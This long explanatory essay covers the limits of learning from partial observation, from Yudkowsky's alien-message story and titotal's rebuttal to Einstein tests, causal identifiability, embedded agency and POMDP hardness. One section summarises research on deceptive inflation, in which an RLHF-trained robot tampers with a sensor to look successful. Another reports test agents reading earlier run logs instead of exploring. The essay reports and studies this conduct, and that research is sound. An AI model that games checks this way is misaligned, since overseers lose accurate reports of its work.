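In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on Solomonoff's method to argue that people badly underestimate how much an agent could learn from a little data. In his short story *That Alien Message*, stars brighten or dim by a factor of 256, timed so that people on Earth see one star change each second. Humanity, which has an average IQ of 140 in the story, reads the changes as a binary message. The message lasts a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid.

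The leading theory is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Researchers guard against fitting theories to noise by showing students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years later and rules out the main rival theory. The third leads to a major revision of the theory of motion, the fourth adds little, and the next three look much as expected.

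Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from one frame showing a bent blade of grass.

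He accepts that there is a limit but argues that it is very high. An agent cannot expect one bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, repetitive data count only at their compressed length, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But twenty bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and an uncompressed high-definition frame contains about 50 million bits.

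A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023, taking the claim to mean that the superintelligence would deduce from three frames alone that Newton's law of gravity is highly probable. It does seem able to learn much else from the frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, its surface markings shift more at the centre than at the edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame reveals acceleration.

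Gravity as an attraction between masses is much harder to find. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law, the force between them is

F = G m₁ m₂ ÷ r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, about ten times the figure in titotal's post, which contains a division error. With nothing else acting on them, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and they would collide after about 1.2 days, rather than the five days given in the post. The correction doesn't change the argument. If a webcam's pixel covers half a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about 1/400,000 of a pixel. Three frames at 30 frames per second span a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

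A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational force between the two apples. Averaging many videos would reduce random disturbances, but air flowing around neighbouring apples might push them together every time, and averaging wouldn't remove that effect. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory using a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal concludes more generally that an agent needs observations that isolate the variable in question, and that it will rarely get them by accident.

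An agent can easily see the apple fall, but the fall has many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Even an agent that guessed that masses attract each other could not tell how the attraction varies with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

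General relativity is further out of reach. The main evidence favouring it over Newton's theory was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal puts the unexplained drift at 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is a 3,600th of a degree), but the usual figure is about 43, as in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026).

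Once the agent has established from 20 frames of video that the apple's acceleration is constant, the 21st adds almost no information. Further observations of the poorly wired lamps also add little, as do the later grids in Yudkowsky's story. titotal also shows readers pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An agent that deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

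### What the commenters replied, and what survives

Several commenters on the physicist's post defended a version of the claim. The most important reply was that an observation of ordinary gravity fits Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, so the choice between them has to rest on simplicity, and Einstein's equation might be as simple as Newton's to a mind that knows the geometry of curved spaces well. The physicist answered that relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but hardly for someone with three pictures.

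Bayes' rule makes it clear what the frames contribute:

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) ÷ P(frames | Newton)

At a webcam's precision, the last ratio is practically 1, so the frames of the apple leave the odds practically unchanged. If Einstein's theory takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's, the odds under Solomonoff's weights are about a million to one in favor of Newton's, both before the first frame and after the third. If Einstein's theory takes fewer bits, it is favored from the start.

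The size of an image doesn't show how much of it bears on gravity, though other commenters argued from the amount of data. One guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while images run to megabytes. titotal's counterexample is a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on.

A subtler objection was that the laws of physics alone don't predict pixels. A complete hypothesis also has to specify the camera, the light, a planet and an apple, and the rules that turn all this into numbers. Solomonoff's method gives less weight to hypotheses that take more bits to specify, so it might rank an odd law that needs little extra description to produce the pixels above the true law, which needs a lot. Another commenter thought the extra rules might fit in about a megabyte, which an image could still hold. These were guesses, and nobody in the exchange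 calculated how many bits the extra rules would take.

A few people proposed that an agent watching through a webcam could study the light. Shadows, reflections and the bending of light in water drops might lead it to electromagnetism and from there to relativity, which is closer to the route Einstein took. But a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which isn't enough to reconstruct a spectrum.

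Yudkowsky's claim holds if it is about what a powerful reasoner could think of. Such an agent could have general relativity among its candidate theories after three frames, because it could have thought of the theory before seeing any. This helps because 20 bits of well-chosen evidence would take the theory from million-to-one odds against to about even, whereas an agent that had never conceived of it would first have to invent it. The general limits he describes also hold.

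The physicist is right that the frames would give the agent no reason to prefer the theory, and that better reasoning could not replace a measurement of Mercury. But two of the supporting arguments go too far. titotal counts the lack of visible attraction between apples as evidence against Newton, but Newton's law predicts that the attraction will be too weak to see. The observation rules out strong attraction but is barely evidence against weak attraction. titotal also objects that Newton's theory needs an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, but Solomonoff's method penalises long descriptions, and a short program can describe an enormous planet.

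The dispute also shows that a link between the seen and the unseen may be too weak to use. Every apple pulls on every other, so the premise P(rest | seen) = P(rest) is strictly false in our world. But for an agent with only a webcam, the premise is nearly true for some facts about gravity.

### Learning from other people's records

The agent with the webcam could also get the evidence about Mercury by reading one sentence in an astronomy book. That sentence draws on generations of work with telescopes, which the agent could never have reproduced by watching apples.

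A written record can tell an agent part of what someone else observed in another place with different sensors. Suppose a caretaker with a master key keeps a log of the lamps, and 95% of the entries are correct. When the log lists a lamp as on, the robot can give that a probability of 0.95, even in the building of coin tosses. The log is also stored outside the robot, so a robot with 100 bits of memory can look up entries as it needs them.

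Records can be outdated or incomplete. If the caretaker copies last week's page, hundreds of entries go out of date together. Ten robots that read the same log don't provide ten independent checks. People also write down only some of what they see. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* reports psychologists' warning that the old texts used to study past societies don't represent the people of the time, because elites wrote most of what survives.

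According to the same article, language models cannot write about scientific breakthroughs that haven't happened yet, and can at best repeat or combine researchers' predictions. This applies the strong reading of the argument from bounded observation to text. It needs the same extra premise, that what people have written carries no information about what they will discover.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to the facts in a language model's training text to gauge how much the text leaves out. Discoveries are by definition among the missing facts. The paper places them on a small frontier of plausible conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, and finds that the frontier does not fully separate discoveries from hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. A model that guesses beyond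 its text will get some things right and others wrong, and will need evidence from outside the text to tell which. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the missing material a good reasoner could work out.

General relativity is also a test case, because Einstein had very little evidence that Newton was wrong. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reviews the evidence Einstein had. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches its weight to about one part in a billion. The drift in Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Einstein was instead bothered by a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields that fill space.

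Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, infers that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would not have found general relativity, because there was almost no error to reduce. It would have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan and stopped there. He thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's starting assumptions but could not come up with those assumptions. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains, he thinks a model can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis, but cannot invent one for which language has no template. He proposes grounding models in physical simulation, although video models have often failed to find physical laws.

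The history is also a strong example of a part teaching someone about the rest, because Einstein reached a theory of planets and starlight largely from other people's results about electricity, magnetism and light. Solomonoff's method could in principle do the same, since it gives more weight to a shorter joint account of gravity and electromagnetism even when neither separate theory makes noticeable errors. Zahavy replies that the simplicity was visible only afterwards, and that Einstein spent years working with clumsier equations first. That is a serious objection for real agents, which have to search for theories one at a time. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it runs every program at once.

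### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers call this kind of experiment an Einstein test. In one proposed version, a committee picks a past breakthrough and gives an AI system only the knowledge that existed before the breakthrough. The system can request experiments, and experts supply the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if it produces a theory equivalent to the historical one.

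The committee can unintentionally reveal the answer. Its members know which facts turned out to matter, so just choosing what to show the system may steer it. The other danger is that later knowledge leaks into the training text.

Several groups have trained models that could be tested this way. The sizes of the second and third models below come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project for Polish. A model's parameters are its weights.

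| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | A later breakthrough it could try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 3.3 billion | special relativity (1905) |
| TypewriterLM | before 1913 | 7.2 billion | general relativity (1915) |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | general relativity, for the 1913 version |
| talkie | end of 1930 | 13 billion | Turing's theory of computation (1936) |

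Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, quote Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it. Their own model couldn't be used to answer it, because people had been writing about relativity for years by 1930, when its training text ends. They tested it instead on computer programming, which that text didn't cover. They gave it a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

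That is learning beyond the training text, though not far beyond it. Levine and colleagues found that the results improved slowly as the models grew. Failures are hard to interpret because old text is poor training data for other reasons. In their experiments, a model trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and basic cleaning raised this to 70%.

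Leakage affected even the talkie project, which was designed to prevent it. The model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later facts can get in through misdated documents, modern introductions to old books, and modern transcription software that inserts them. Levine and colleagues also used a present-day AI model to grade talkie's answers while they trained it to converse, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour. According to the model card for one GPT-1900 version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard base model includes some text from after 1900. The builder trained this version from a stricter base, as a step towards a model for making discoveries.

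A training cut-off is difficult to check. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, tests the model's cut-off with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model and whether the model can answer a question about the event. A correct answer about an event after 1913 is a sign that later text leaked into the training data, but a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't rule out leakage, since the model could have learned it from a modern account.

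Surprise is weaker evidence than recall. A model's surprise usually rises for events after its cut-off, but *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of classical Chinese models, found a similar rise in models without the same cut-off, including one trained on the work used for the test. In the model built to stop at 1840, the rise was gradual and began early. The court chronicles in its training text ended in 1820, because officials did not compile the next set until 1856.

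Other researchers use current models and disguise the discovery instead. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, remove the specialist terms from landmark discoveries and present them as puzzles. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a disguise can change the result. A model with 20 billion parameters read pairs of explanations from five episodes, three historical and two invented, and had to choose which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. It chose correctly 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the names were replaced. Even then, it got Einstein's relativity right every time, because the theory is recognizable from its algebra even with the symbols renamed.

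An invented world avoids the problem, since no book describes its laws. ARIA (2026), the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tests AI agents in such worlds, where each agent has to work out the rules of a hidden simulator from its own investigations. In early runs, some agents could see logs from previous attempts, and they sometimes tried to read those instead of exploring. This spoiled the test, but it would be sensible for an inspection robot to read such logs before trying 1,000 doors.

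## What can no amount of observation settle?

The inspection robot would learn something new from a longer patrol, a master key or a caretaker's log. But some questions about its world would stay open however long it observed, because the answers make no difference to anything that reaches its sensors. A feature of the environment is identifiable if enough observation would determine it.

### Worlds that produce the same observations

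Two environments are observationally equivalent if, under every policy, each sequence of observations has the same probability in both. For any actions a that the agent might choose and any observations o, this means

P₁(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) = P₂(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two environments by the ratio of these probabilities, which is always 1. An agent that starts at three to one in favour of the first environment will still be at three to one after a million observations. Greater intelligence would not help, because the ratio depends only on the two environments.

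Suppose the robot reads a flickering lamp once a minute in one of two buildings. In the first, a hidden relay controls the lamp, which is on with probability 0.8 when the relay is up and 0.2 when it is down. Each minute the relay is equally likely to be up or down, regardless of its earlier positions. The lamp is therefore on with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 at every reading, and earlier readings don't help predict the next. The second building has no relay, and the lamp is on with probability 0.5 at each reading, independently of the others. An agent that can only read the lamp cannot tell which building it is in, however many readings it takes.

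That changes if the relay tends to stay where it is. If it keeps its position from one minute to the next with probability 0.9, successive readings agree 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% when there is no relay. A few hundred readings would reveal the difference even though the robot never sees the relay, so a hidden state can be identifiable.

A lamp in a sealed room is not identifiable if nothing outside the room depends on it. The master switch let the robot learn about rooms it could not enter, but the robot's confidence about the sealed room still rests partly on a starting belief that no observation has tested. Suppose it compares a world where the switch controls all 1,000 lamps with one where the switch controls 999 and the sealed lamp is always off. If the other lamps are all on, both worlds fit everything the robot can see. If it began with odds of 1,000 to one in favour of the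 first world, it will keep exactly those odds.

Few real lamps are sealed so well that they have no effect a robot can measure from outside the room. If every lit lamp draws 10 watts, and the robot counts 500 lit lamps in the other 999 rooms while the building's meter reads 5,010 watts, the sealed lamp must be on.

### Learning a fact from its regular effects

An agent can sometimes learn about a fact it never observes, even without a meter. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman, 2021) describes a door that opens after two knocks and closes after one more. The agent sees only whether the door is open. As it keeps knocking, it sees the repeating sequence closed, closed, open.

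The agent knows that its world is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Since a knock sometimes opens the closed door and sometimes doesn't, there must be two kinds of closed state. The agent also knows that its world contains exactly one fact besides whether the door is open, so that fact must differ between the two. It can work out that the fact changes as it knocks and has the same value after every third knock, but it can never learn in which of the two closed states the fact is true.

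The inference requires assuming determinism, but an agent without that assumption could conclude almost as much. If a closed door opened at random on half of all knocks, and an open one always closed, the chance of ten perfect cycles in a row would be about one in a million (0.25¹⁰).

Another of the paper's examples is a box whose walls are opaque when it is empty and transparent when it is full. An agent that has seen the full box, and knows that a given state always looks the same, can conclude that an opaque box is empty.

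In other cases, the question stays open even though the effects are regular. Bolander and colleagues also consider two rooms, with a switch in the left one and a lamp in the right one. The agent sees the switch only from the left room and the lamp only from the right. It flips the switch, walks across and finds the lamp on. The switch may have lit the lamp at once, or the circuit may also contain a movement detector, so that the lamp came on only when the agent walked in. No sequence of flips and walks can distinguish these wirings. In each of the four situations it can be in, the agent cannot observe one fact with two possible values, so 2⁴ = 16 complete worlds fit everything it could ever see.

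Preferring simple explanations doesn't necessarily help. Bolander and colleagues state that even a learner that always chooses the smallest description of its world could not settle on the correct one here. They therefore redefine success. Their algorithm counts as correct if it finds everything the agent's observations allow, and they prove that it does so once it has seen every kind of transition.

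Equivalence depends on which sensors and actions the agent has. A camera left running in the right-hand room would show whether the lamp was on while the agent was away.

### Describing the world by predictions alone

If some hidden differences never show up in observations, an agent could leave them out of its description of the world. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed a way to do this, called predictive state representations. These replace the belief state, which consists of probabilities for hidden states, with a predictive state made up of probabilities for future observations.

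The basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as "go through door 12 and see a lit lamp". The prediction for a test is the probability that the agent would get those observations if it took those actions. The agent stores predictions for a few core tests and can calculate the rest from them. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that a POMDP with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests.

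For the relay that usually keeps its position, it is enough to store the probability y that the next reading will find the lamp on. It starts at 0.5, and the agent updates it after each reading:

- if the lamp was on, y′ = 0.9 − 0.128 ÷ y
- if the lamp was off, y′ = 0.1 + 0.128 ÷ (1 − y)

Two lit readings in a row take y from 0.5 to 0.644 and then to 0.701. The belief-state calculation gives the same numbers, but these formulas have no term for the relay. For the relay that moves at random every minute, y would stay at 0.5, and the relay would drop out of the description.

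One view is that the agent loses nothing by this. It can check any prediction by carrying out the test, but it can check a claim about a hidden state only through such predictions. If its goal is to receive certain observations, or rewards that it can see, the same policy is best in any two worlds where the same predictions hold.

The opposing view is that an agent can have goals about the world itself. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay that classifies agents by what they value, gives the example of an agent that wants there to be many paperclips but has only a computer screen and keyboard. The screen sometimes shows information related to the number of paperclips, such as news. But no prediction about the screen refers to paperclips that don't affect what it shows.

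Suppose the robot finds a button labelled "sealed lamp off", and pressing it changes nothing that the robot can see. If the robot wanted the lamp off and thought the label was probably right, it would have a reason to press the button. A purely predictive description can't express that reason, because the predictions are the same whether or not the robot presses the button. However, the robot could never find out whether pressing it had worked.

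An outsider would also have trouble telling which kind of goal an agent has. The essay describes Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, apparently because she values the real world. But she would also refuse if she valued only her own observations and intensely disliked the observation of entering the machine. The essay adopts the first explanation because it is simpler. Behaviour can still rule out some goals. If the whole environment is one switch, and an optimal agent flips it at every step, the agent can't value only the switch's position.

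Predictive states keep everything that matters for prediction, but they can't represent some goals. They are also tied to a fixed set of sensors and actions. If an engineer later put a window in the sealed room, a robot that had kept a hypothesis about the lamp could predict what it would see there, but one that had stored only its old predictions would have no basis for doing so.

### What watching cannot reveal about acting

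The definition of observational equivalence covers every policy, so it assumes that the agent can experiment. An agent that only watches can settle much less. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues made this precise in the causal hierarchy theorem, which builds on Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: which things occur together, what would happen if someone acted, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

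Suppose the robot watches a caretaker put dehumidifiers in some rooms, and then records which lamps fail within a year. In building A, half the rooms are damp, but the robot's sensors don't detect dampness. The caretaker puts a dehumidifier in 80% of the damp rooms and 20% of the dry ones. In damp rooms, 50% of lamps fail without a dehumidifier and 40% fail with one. In dry rooms, the figures are 20% and 10%. A dehumidifier therefore cuts the failure rate by ten percentage points in either kind of room.

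The robot sees the opposite, with more failures in rooms that have a dehumidifier. Of the rooms with a dehumidifier, 80% are damp, so their failure rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Of the rooms without one, only 20% are damp, so their failure rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%. Dampness is a confounder, a common cause of the caretaker's choice and the lamp failures.

In building B, no room is damp, the caretaker puts dehumidifiers in half the rooms at random, and the machines damage lamps.

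| Lamp failures | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Caretaker chose to install a dehumidifier | 34% | 34% |
| Caretaker chose not to | 26% | 26% |
| Robot installs one in a randomly chosen room | 25% | 34% |
| Robot leaves a randomly chosen room without one | 35% | 26% |

A robot that can only watch cannot learn which of the two buildings it is in, but one that can install dehumidifiers can find out by experiment. If the robot tosses a coin to decide which rooms get a dehumidifier, damp and dry rooms are equally likely to get one. In building A the failure rates are then the averages over both kinds of room, 25% with a dehumidifier and 35% without.

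Bareinboim and colleagues consider causal models in which each variable follows a rule based on other variables and on chance. They prove that for almost all such models, observational data leave at least one question about the effects of acting undetermined. "Almost all" here means that a model picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being an exception.

The theorem is about what an agent can determine from data alone, but the agent may also know something about causes. A robot with a humidity sensor could compare damp rooms with damp rooms and dry rooms with dry rooms, find a ten-point benefit in each, and calculate the 25% and 35% without installing anything. But it would have to know that dampness was the only common cause, which observational data don't generally establish.

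Experiments don't settle everything either. Suppose half of all lamps fail with a dehumidifier and half fail without one. The machine may have no effect on any lamp, or it may save half of the lamps and destroy the other half. Each lamp goes through the year either with a dehumidifier or without one, so both possibilities produce the same results in every experiment. They differ in whether a particular lamp that failed would have survived under the other treatment. Questions like this belong to the third level of the hierarchy, and the theorem shows that data from acting generally leave them undetermined too.

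### An agent inside the world it models

Demski and Garrabrant's argument about Emmy also applies to the robot. Because the robot is part of the building, a complete model of its world would have to include a full model of the robot, and would not fit inside the robot.

One objection to this argument is that some structures contain complete descriptions of themselves. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. It stores a template of the program with a gap in it, plus an instruction to fill the gap with a copy of the template, which avoids an endless series of copies within copies. A robot could similarly store a description of the building with a gap where its own memory belongs and a rule for filling the gap. If the rest of the building has a short description, such as "all lamps on", the complete description can fit in the robot's memory.

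This works only for some worlds. A memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, while 1,000 lamps have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so each memory content would have to stand for 2⁹⁰⁰ settings on average. In general, an agent that makes up less than half of its world, measured in bits, can't have a separate description for every possible state of the rest. In the unbounded worlds that Lewandowski and colleagues study, an agent can't close this gap by growing.

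The quine shows that self-reference alone doesn't prevent an agent from having a complete and correct model. But no agent smaller than the rest of its world can be sure of having one, whatever the world turns out to be like. Even an agent with the right model could not predict tomorrow in full detail, because it would have to simulate itself running the simulation, which it could not finish before tomorrow came.

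Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves a related limit, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they develop. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system. Some different states of the whole system must therefore leave the observer in the same state.

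Breuer's limit applies to a single moment, whereas the robot can never learn the sealed lamp's setting. It can still find out the setting of any lamp in the open rooms by going to look.

A model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build something else, so only a map that gives probabilities can be right. Suppose the builders go left if the map gives left less than a 50% chance, go right if it gives left more than 50%, and toss a coin at exactly 50%. The map should then give 50%. Demski and Garrabrant describe a general version of this solution, called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult the oracle, and gives random answers where a definite one would create a contradiction. It allows agents to reason about each other without an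 infinite loop, but it assumes that they have unlimited computing power.

### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert looks for limits that would apply under any laws of physics. He defines an inference device as any physical system that someone can set up with a question and that then answers yes or no. A camera, a weather model and a diary all qualify, so the definition covers observation, prediction and memory. A device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, the device has a setup that gives the right answer in every possible history of the universe where it is set up that way.

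Every device fails to infer something. Suppose someone asks a device at noon, "Will your answer at one o'clock be no?" If it answers yes at one o'clock, its answer is not no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it should have said yes. The proof doesn't depend on how the device works or how much it knows.

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert applies this limit to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the present state of the universe and can calculate its entire future. The limit holds even if the universe has a finite number of states, and even if the demon can compute things no ordinary computer can. Building a second demon to answer the questions the first gets wrong would not remove the limit, because the two demons together form a single device, which must also get some question wrong.

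Wolpert also shows that no two devices can infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If we set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, they can't both succeed. So a universe can contain at most one strong inference device, which Wolpert defines as the counterpart of a universal computer (a computer that can run any other computer's programs).

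These theorems assume very little about physics but set a high standard for the device, which must give a definite answer that is right every time. They also treat every possible question as one that someone could ask. They rule out a device that never fails, but not one that is right about every lamp in the building. The question it can't answer correctly may concern only its own answer, so Wolpert's results alone give no reason to think that an agent must be ignorant of most of its world.

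In practice, an agent may be unable to predict something correctly when its prediction affects the outcome. If someone wired a lamp to show the opposite of whatever a robot announced, the robot could not announce the lamp's state correctly, even with a perfect view of the wiring.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

An agent may be trying to learn what a person wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares examples of an agent's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the person's choices, and the agent learns to score well on that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses the case where the person sees only part of what the agent did.

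Suppose a judge watches a panel with one light while the robot repairs lamps. The light is green if the robot has fixed the lamp, but also if it has tampered with the sensor. It is red if the robot has done nothing, an outcome that the judge values at 0. When the light is green, the judge thinks there is a 90% chance of a real repair and a 10% chance of tampering. If F is the value of a repair to the judge, and T is the value of tampering, the judge's choices reflect

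0.9F + 0.1T

Suppose the feedback shows this sum to be 8. The judge might value a repair at 10 and tampering at −10, since 9 − 1 = 8. Or the judge might not care how the light turns green and value both at 8. Starting from any solution, we can add 1 to F and subtract 9 from T without changing any verdict, so more feedback of the same kind would only confirm the 8.

Two reward functions cannot be told apart if the average difference between them, taken over the possibilities the judge has in mind, is the same whatever the judge sees. Lang and colleagues prove that some of this ambiguity can remain even when the algorithm knows exactly what the judge can see. In that case, no algorithm can be expected to find the right reward function without further assumptions about what people are likely to want.

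An algorithm that wrongly assumes the judge sees everything creates a worse problem. It gives both ways of getting a green light a score of 8, so a robot that finds tampering easier will tamper. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its performance look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent puts unnecessary effort into making good work visible, such as spending an hour photographing a one-minute repair.

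A different view can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the judge sometimes sees a blurred photograph of the sensor instead of the light, and one such photograph makes a repair and tampering seem equally likely. The judge's choices then also reveal the value of 0.5F + 0.5T. If this is 0, the only solution is F = 10 and T = −10. If it is 8, then F and T are both 8. In a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues found that modelling the judge's limited view can improve an agent's performance. They recommend more research on such methods for cases where a limited view is unavoidable.

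The analysis assumes that the judge works out the average value of everything that might have happened and usually chooses the better option. The judge's errors are random and more frequent when the options are close. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic for people. A person watching the panel might never think of tampering, in which case their verdicts on the green light would reveal only F, and T could be anything.

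## How much harder is learning when the state is hidden?

Even if enough observation would settle a question about the world, an agent may not have time to make that many observations or to work out how to act on them. The time it needs depends on whether it is planning or learning. A planning agent already knows the transition and observation probabilities, T and O, and has to find a good policy, while a learning agent has to discover from experience how the environment behaves. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot was planning, because it had a correct map of its corridors, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has to learn. A hidden state can make both planning and learning much harder, for different reasons, and some problems are trivial to plan but nearly impossible to learn.

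### Planning with a known model

If the agent can see the state, it can plan by working backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, uses those results to find the best action at the step before, and continues to the start. With 100 states, 100 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 100 million small calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Working backwards from states fails when the state is hidden, because the best action can depend on the whole history. With two actions and two possible observations, the number of histories quadruples at every step and passes a trillion after 20 steps, a problem called the curse of history. The agent could plan over belief states instead, but there are too many of those as well, which is called the curse of dimensionality. If the agent rounds every probability to a multiple of a tenth, there are 92,378 possible beliefs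 about ten states and about 43 trillion about 100 states.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for a fixed number of steps with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. A problem in the class is complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, is also PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

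Accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that later proofs extended the hardness result to finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best achievable reward. They also prove that, if a standard conjecture about computation is true, some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description, so an agent could not store such a policy even if it were given one.

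Planning becomes harder still when there is no fixed last step. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm, even with unlimited time and memory, can always determine whether there is a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. A search may settle the question by finding such a plan, but if it keeps finding nothing, there is no general way to tell whether to continue.

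The proof is easiest to see for an agent that receives no observations. Its plan is a string of actions, and the question is whether any string would bring a simple random machine into a successful state with more than, say, 90% probability. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm could answer this for every such machine. A later paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad class of problems in which the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed time limit.

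Despite this result, an algorithm can find approximate answers when the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and is weighted 1% less than the previous step's. Rewards after the first 1,000 steps then add at most 0.0043 to the total, so the agent can ignore them and solve a 1,000-step problem instead. Solving that problem may still take far too long.

These worst-case theorems rule out a method that works well on every POMDP, but they don't show that a particular robot's problem is hard.

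### A lock with a million codes

A combination lock shows how learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Only one six-digit sequence opens the lock, and it resets after each attempt. Anyone who knows the code has a perfect plan, which is to enter it.

Suppose a six-digit lock has a lamp that shows after each digit whether the sequence so far is correct. The agent tries up to ten digits in the first position, keeps the one that works, and moves to the second. It needs at most 60 attempts, and 33 on average. Without the lamp, it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, so it needs up to a million attempts, and about 500,000 on average. At one attempt a minute, opening the lock takes at most an hour with the lamp and up to almost two years without it.

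The only hidden fact is whether the agent is still on the correct path. When the lamp reveals this, a wrong first digit rules out 100,000 codes at once, whereas a failed attempt without the lamp rules out only one. A designer who can show the agent the hidden state during practice effectively gives it the same information as the lamp.

Researchers use locks like this to prove a general lower bound. With A actions, H steps and no useful observation before the last step, the agent has to find the right sequence of H − 1 choices. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, show that there are problems of this kind where any learner needs a number of attempts proportional to

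Aᴴ⁻¹

to have at least an even chance of finding a good policy. Here A is 10 and H is 7, counting the final step at which the lock opens or stays shut, which gives a million. Four more digits would raise it to ten billion.

This bound counts attempts, so a faster computer or better reasoning would not reduce it. It applies when the agent has no useful prior knowledge about the code. If the agent knows the owner chose a date in a particular century, written as day, month and year, it needs at most about 36,525 attempts. Knowledge from elsewhere can substitute for some of the missing observations, as the caretaker's log did in the building of coin tosses.

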